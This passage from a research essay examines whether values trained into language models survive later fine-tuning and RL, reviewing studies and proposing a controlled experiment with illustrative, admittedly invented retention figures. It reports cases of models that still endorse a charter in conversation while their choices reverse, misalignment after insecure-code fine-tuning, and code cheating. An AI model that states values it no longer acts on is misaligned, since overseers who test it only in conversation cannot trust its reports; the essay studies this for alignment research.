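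Losing such examples can matter even if they are rare. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes evidence that memorizing atypical examples improves a model's performance on similar rare cases. A disposition does not depend on any single document, so losing unusual ones should hardly affect it, but the risk is greater for situations that few documents cover. For instance, a model might remain honest in customer service but become less honest in the few settings where the documents showed honesty having bad consequences.

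Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about the rules of an invented programming language, Python 4, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Later fine-tuning demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size followed the demonstrated rules more often and the other four less often, even though the examples did not contradict those four. This suggests that values left out of later training could also weaken, though the experiment tested only coding conventions.

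### What a character adds to a single disposition

A character consists of many dispositions, which people expect to fit together, appear in different situations and follow from reasons. These connections could help a character last, because practicing one disposition might strengthen the others. But the connections could also be lost while each disposition still looks intact when tested alone.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, measured how closely such dispositions go together by comparing OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and chance would produce between −0.019 and 0.029. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, against 15–21%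 expected by chance. Good behavior on one test therefore only weakly predicts good behavior on another.

Training had a broader effect than these correlations suggest. When the researchers replaced 5% of a model's RL data with health conversations that rewarded good conduct, the model did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests for cheating on code. They also trained a model on conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits in several domains. It kept more of its good behavior than a baseline did after both were trained to give bad medical advice. This suggests that broad training in good conduct can help a model keep its good character, but the researchers say more work is needed to establish why.

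Models are usually not fully consistent across roles. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models that were told they were an ordinary person talking with a counselor. In other roles, the change in belief was 44–88% as large. Models that had learned to think of themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often, but believing they were unlovable had no clear effect on behavior. Testing one behavior in one role can therefore miss a belief that is present, or make a narrow belief look general.

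Values differ from habits partly because reasons support them. De la Fuente and Conmy used math problems to train a model to box its answers, and the habit rarely spread to other questions. When every training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the model boxed about 95% of its non-math answers. But an irrelevant sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set, still raised the rate to 62.5%, so the content of the reason cannot explain the whole gain. Reasons also strengthened concern for animals and self-preservation, although the comparison answers in those cases still contained practical reasons.

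These tests measured how far the conduct spread but not how long it lasted. A reason might help a disposition survive, because a model that retains the reason can use it to work out the right conduct in an unfamiliar case. The reason might also outlast the conduct, since it is a statement that a model can store like a fact.

The dispatcher shows how large that gap can become. Baines and colleagues found that it still knew the charter's clauses after the contrary examples had reversed its choices. In chat, it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have seen almost no loss. RL produced a similar gap in a different model. Without written reasoning, that model's advantage over a control in following the charter was 34% after supervised fine-tuning and 8% after RL on the same kind of ambiguous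 choices. With written reasoning, it often considered the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

A gap between reciting a fact and using it can indicate how well the fact will last. O'Neill and colleagues compared 15 ways of teaching facts. Methods that left a larger gap immediately after teaching a fact also tended to leave fewer facts usable after twenty had been taught (rank correlation −0.68). If values behave the same way, a gap soon after training between what a model says it values and what it does would be a warning that the model may later lose those values. This has not been tested.

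A model could also keep a trait on average while showing it less consistently. Suppose a model admits its mistakes 80% of the time in each of ten situations, and after later training it always does so in eight of them and never in the other two. The average is still 80%, so retention against an unchanged control is 100%, even though the model is less consistent. The memorized documents studied by Banaei and colleagues show a similar pattern. Most of the average effect survived post-training, but the correlation between each document's effect before and after was only 0.32, so the memory had shifted from some documents to others.

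Models can also be inconsistent when asked the same question repeatedly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measures how stable models' ratings are when they answer the same questions several times while playing the same character. Stability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the instability. After secure code, answers mostly varied by one point on the scale. But after insecure code, GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 pairs of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

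To detect a loss of consistency, a developer would need to record how much a model's behavior varies across situations and repeated answers, as well as its average behavior. It would also help to check whether the model's stated values still predict its choices, and whether changing its name or role changes its behavior.

### What spoils present comparisons

*When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether audio-language models keep knowledge about music longer if they learned it from recordings or from written descriptions. It sets four conditions for a fair comparison: the two versions must teach the same thing, they must face the same later training, the written version must not give away the answer, and the researchers must record how strongly the model learned each version, because content that it learned better has more to lose. Under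 these conditions, the models forgot what they had learned from text more than what they had learned from audio.

A passage, a fact and a disposition cannot meet the requirement to teach the same thing. That makes the other conditions more important, and the studies that researchers cite about dispositions usually break several of them:

- The number of tokens differs enormously. O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact with 24 short examples, while Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens for one broad disposition. Tokens are also a poor measure of dose. In each fine-tuning example given to the dispatcher, the assistant's reply made up only about 2% of the text.
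- The content differs in age, since most studies compare a recent behavior with knowledge from pretraining. Age is also hard to separate from learning rate, as the two groups of documents in Banaei and colleagues' experiment showed.
- The tests differ, and small changes to a test can reverse a result. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), researchers tried to train small models to check their work and admit uncertainty. Two apparent successes reversed when the researchers allowed longer answers and gave the judge the same instructions for every model.
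- The baseline moves, as it did for the papers that Banaei and colleagues held out.
- Dispositions installed by fine-tuning stand in for dispositions from pretraining, which may be sturdier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which post-training had more trouble removing behaviors learned in pretraining than the reverse. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite Ji and colleagues for a similar claim, although those experiments installed the behavior by fine-tuning.

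Researchers can also create apparent forgetting in the way they compute a score. *InstructReplay* measures it as

F = (1/5) Σ max(0, G⁰ₖ − Gₖ)

where G⁰ₖ is the score on benchmark k before training and Gₖ is the score afterwards. Counting only declines means that a gain on one benchmark cannot hide a loss on another. But random variation alone will push some scores down, so F will usually be above zero even for a model that has forgotten nothing. A matched control would show how much of F is noise.

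### An experiment that would be fair

No published study appears to have followed passages, facts and dispositions through the same later training. The dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues comes closest. It included controls with the same number of midtraining tokens, several model sizes, up to 1 billion midtraining tokens, and later data that contradicted the disposition. But it did not include memorized passages or a relearning test, and most conditions had only one run.

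A better experiment could start from a 12-billion-parameter base model, because midtraining had no effect on the behavior of the 4-billion-parameter one. Researchers would write 60 matched pairs of items of each kind and randomly choose one item from each pair for the training data. They would use the other item to measure how much the score changes without exposure, as Banaei and colleagues did with held-out papers.

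| Kind of content | What the documents contain | Items inserted | Documents per item | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Exact copies of a 500-token passage | 48, plus 12 repeated more | 250, or 1,000 for the 12 | 12 million |
| Facts | A new 500-token text about the same invented fact | 48, plus 12 repeated more | 250, or 1,000 for the 12 | 12 million |
| Dispositions | A new 500-token scene showing the same conduct | 48, plus 12 repeated more | 250, or 1,000 for the 12 | 12 million |

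The experiment includes two levels of repetition because a disposition might last longer simply from appearing in more documents. Half of the dispositions should be arbitrary habits, such as always naming the second-best option, and half should be conduct that ordinary text often shows, such as admitting a mistake, so that the experiment can measure the effect of unplanned practice. For the passages, the experiment could follow *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which removed book excerpts that a comparison model already knew, then spread the rest over 12 groups with 1 to 128 exposures, balanced by how predictable each excerpt was.

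The 36 million tokens would make up 1% of a 3.6-billion-token stretch of ordinary training, at a constant learning rate. A control would get other ordinary text in their place. Both models would then train on another 10 billion tokens in five versions:

- ordinary text with nothing about the inserted items
- the same text with contrary material, at 1% of the original dose
- the same text with contrary material, at 10% of the original dose
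- the same text with supporting material, at 1% of the original dose
- the same text with supporting material, at 10% of the original dose

At 1%, that is 120,000 tokens for each kind of content. Contrary material would change the ending of a passage, replace the answer to a fact with another of the same type, or, for a disposition, show a scene in which someone does the opposite. Supporting material would repeat the passage exactly, reword the fact, or show the conduct in a new situation. Half of the material for facts and dispositions should be documents and half assistant replies, to test whether replies do more damage.

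All three kinds need a common score. After 250 copies the model will probably recite nearly every passage, so accuracy would start at its ceiling. A margin has no ceiling:

margin = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Here "right" is the inserted ending, answer or action, and "wrong" is a plausible alternative of similar length. Researchers would compute retention from this margin, comparing items that the model learned roughly equally well. They would also need more natural tests, in which the model recites the passage for memorized text, answers an open question for facts, and acts in a simulated task for dispositions. The simulated task should cover 20 situations, eight of them absent from the documents, with five attempts at each.

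Forgetting is fastest at the start, so the checkpoints should be close together early on: immediately after insertion, then after 10 million, 30 million, 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion tokens. With three random seeds, the design needs 30 long runs. Together they would take about as much computation as pretraining and midtraining one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues used.

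At the end, each model would relearn half of the items from a few examples. The saving compares the number of examples it needs with the number the control needs to learn them for the first time:

saving = 1 − n(treated) / n(control)

If the control needs 400 examples and the treated model needs 100, the saving is 75%, which would mean much of the content was still in the weights. Researchers could also test the items they did not refresh. If those improve too, the later training had probably hidden all the items together.

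The next table shows what the main possible results would look like, with invented retention figures.

| Possible explanation | Dispositions after unrelated text | Facts after unrelated text | Dispositions after 1% contrary | Facts after 1% contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth protects dispositions | 70% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Later conduct overwrites dispositions | 40% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| Only the number of documents matters | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

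In the first case, developers would have good reason to plant dispositions early and expect them to last. In the second, they would have to keep contrary behavior out of all later training, or keep training on the desired behavior alongside it. In the third, the difference between dispositions and facts would come from how much text developers write about each. If so, items with 1,000 documents should last longer than those with 250, for both facts and dispositions.

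Retention could also be mixed, at 70% after unrelated text and 5% after contrary text. That would fit the lasting effects Tice and colleagues found after fairly neutral post-training, and the fragility Baines and colleagues found under contrary examples. The relearning test would then matter most. If dispositions showed a large saving in relearning, a small refresher might restore them, and the developer could run one after each stage of post-training. If the saving were close to zero, the contrary data would have erased what the documents taught, and the developer would have to teach it again.
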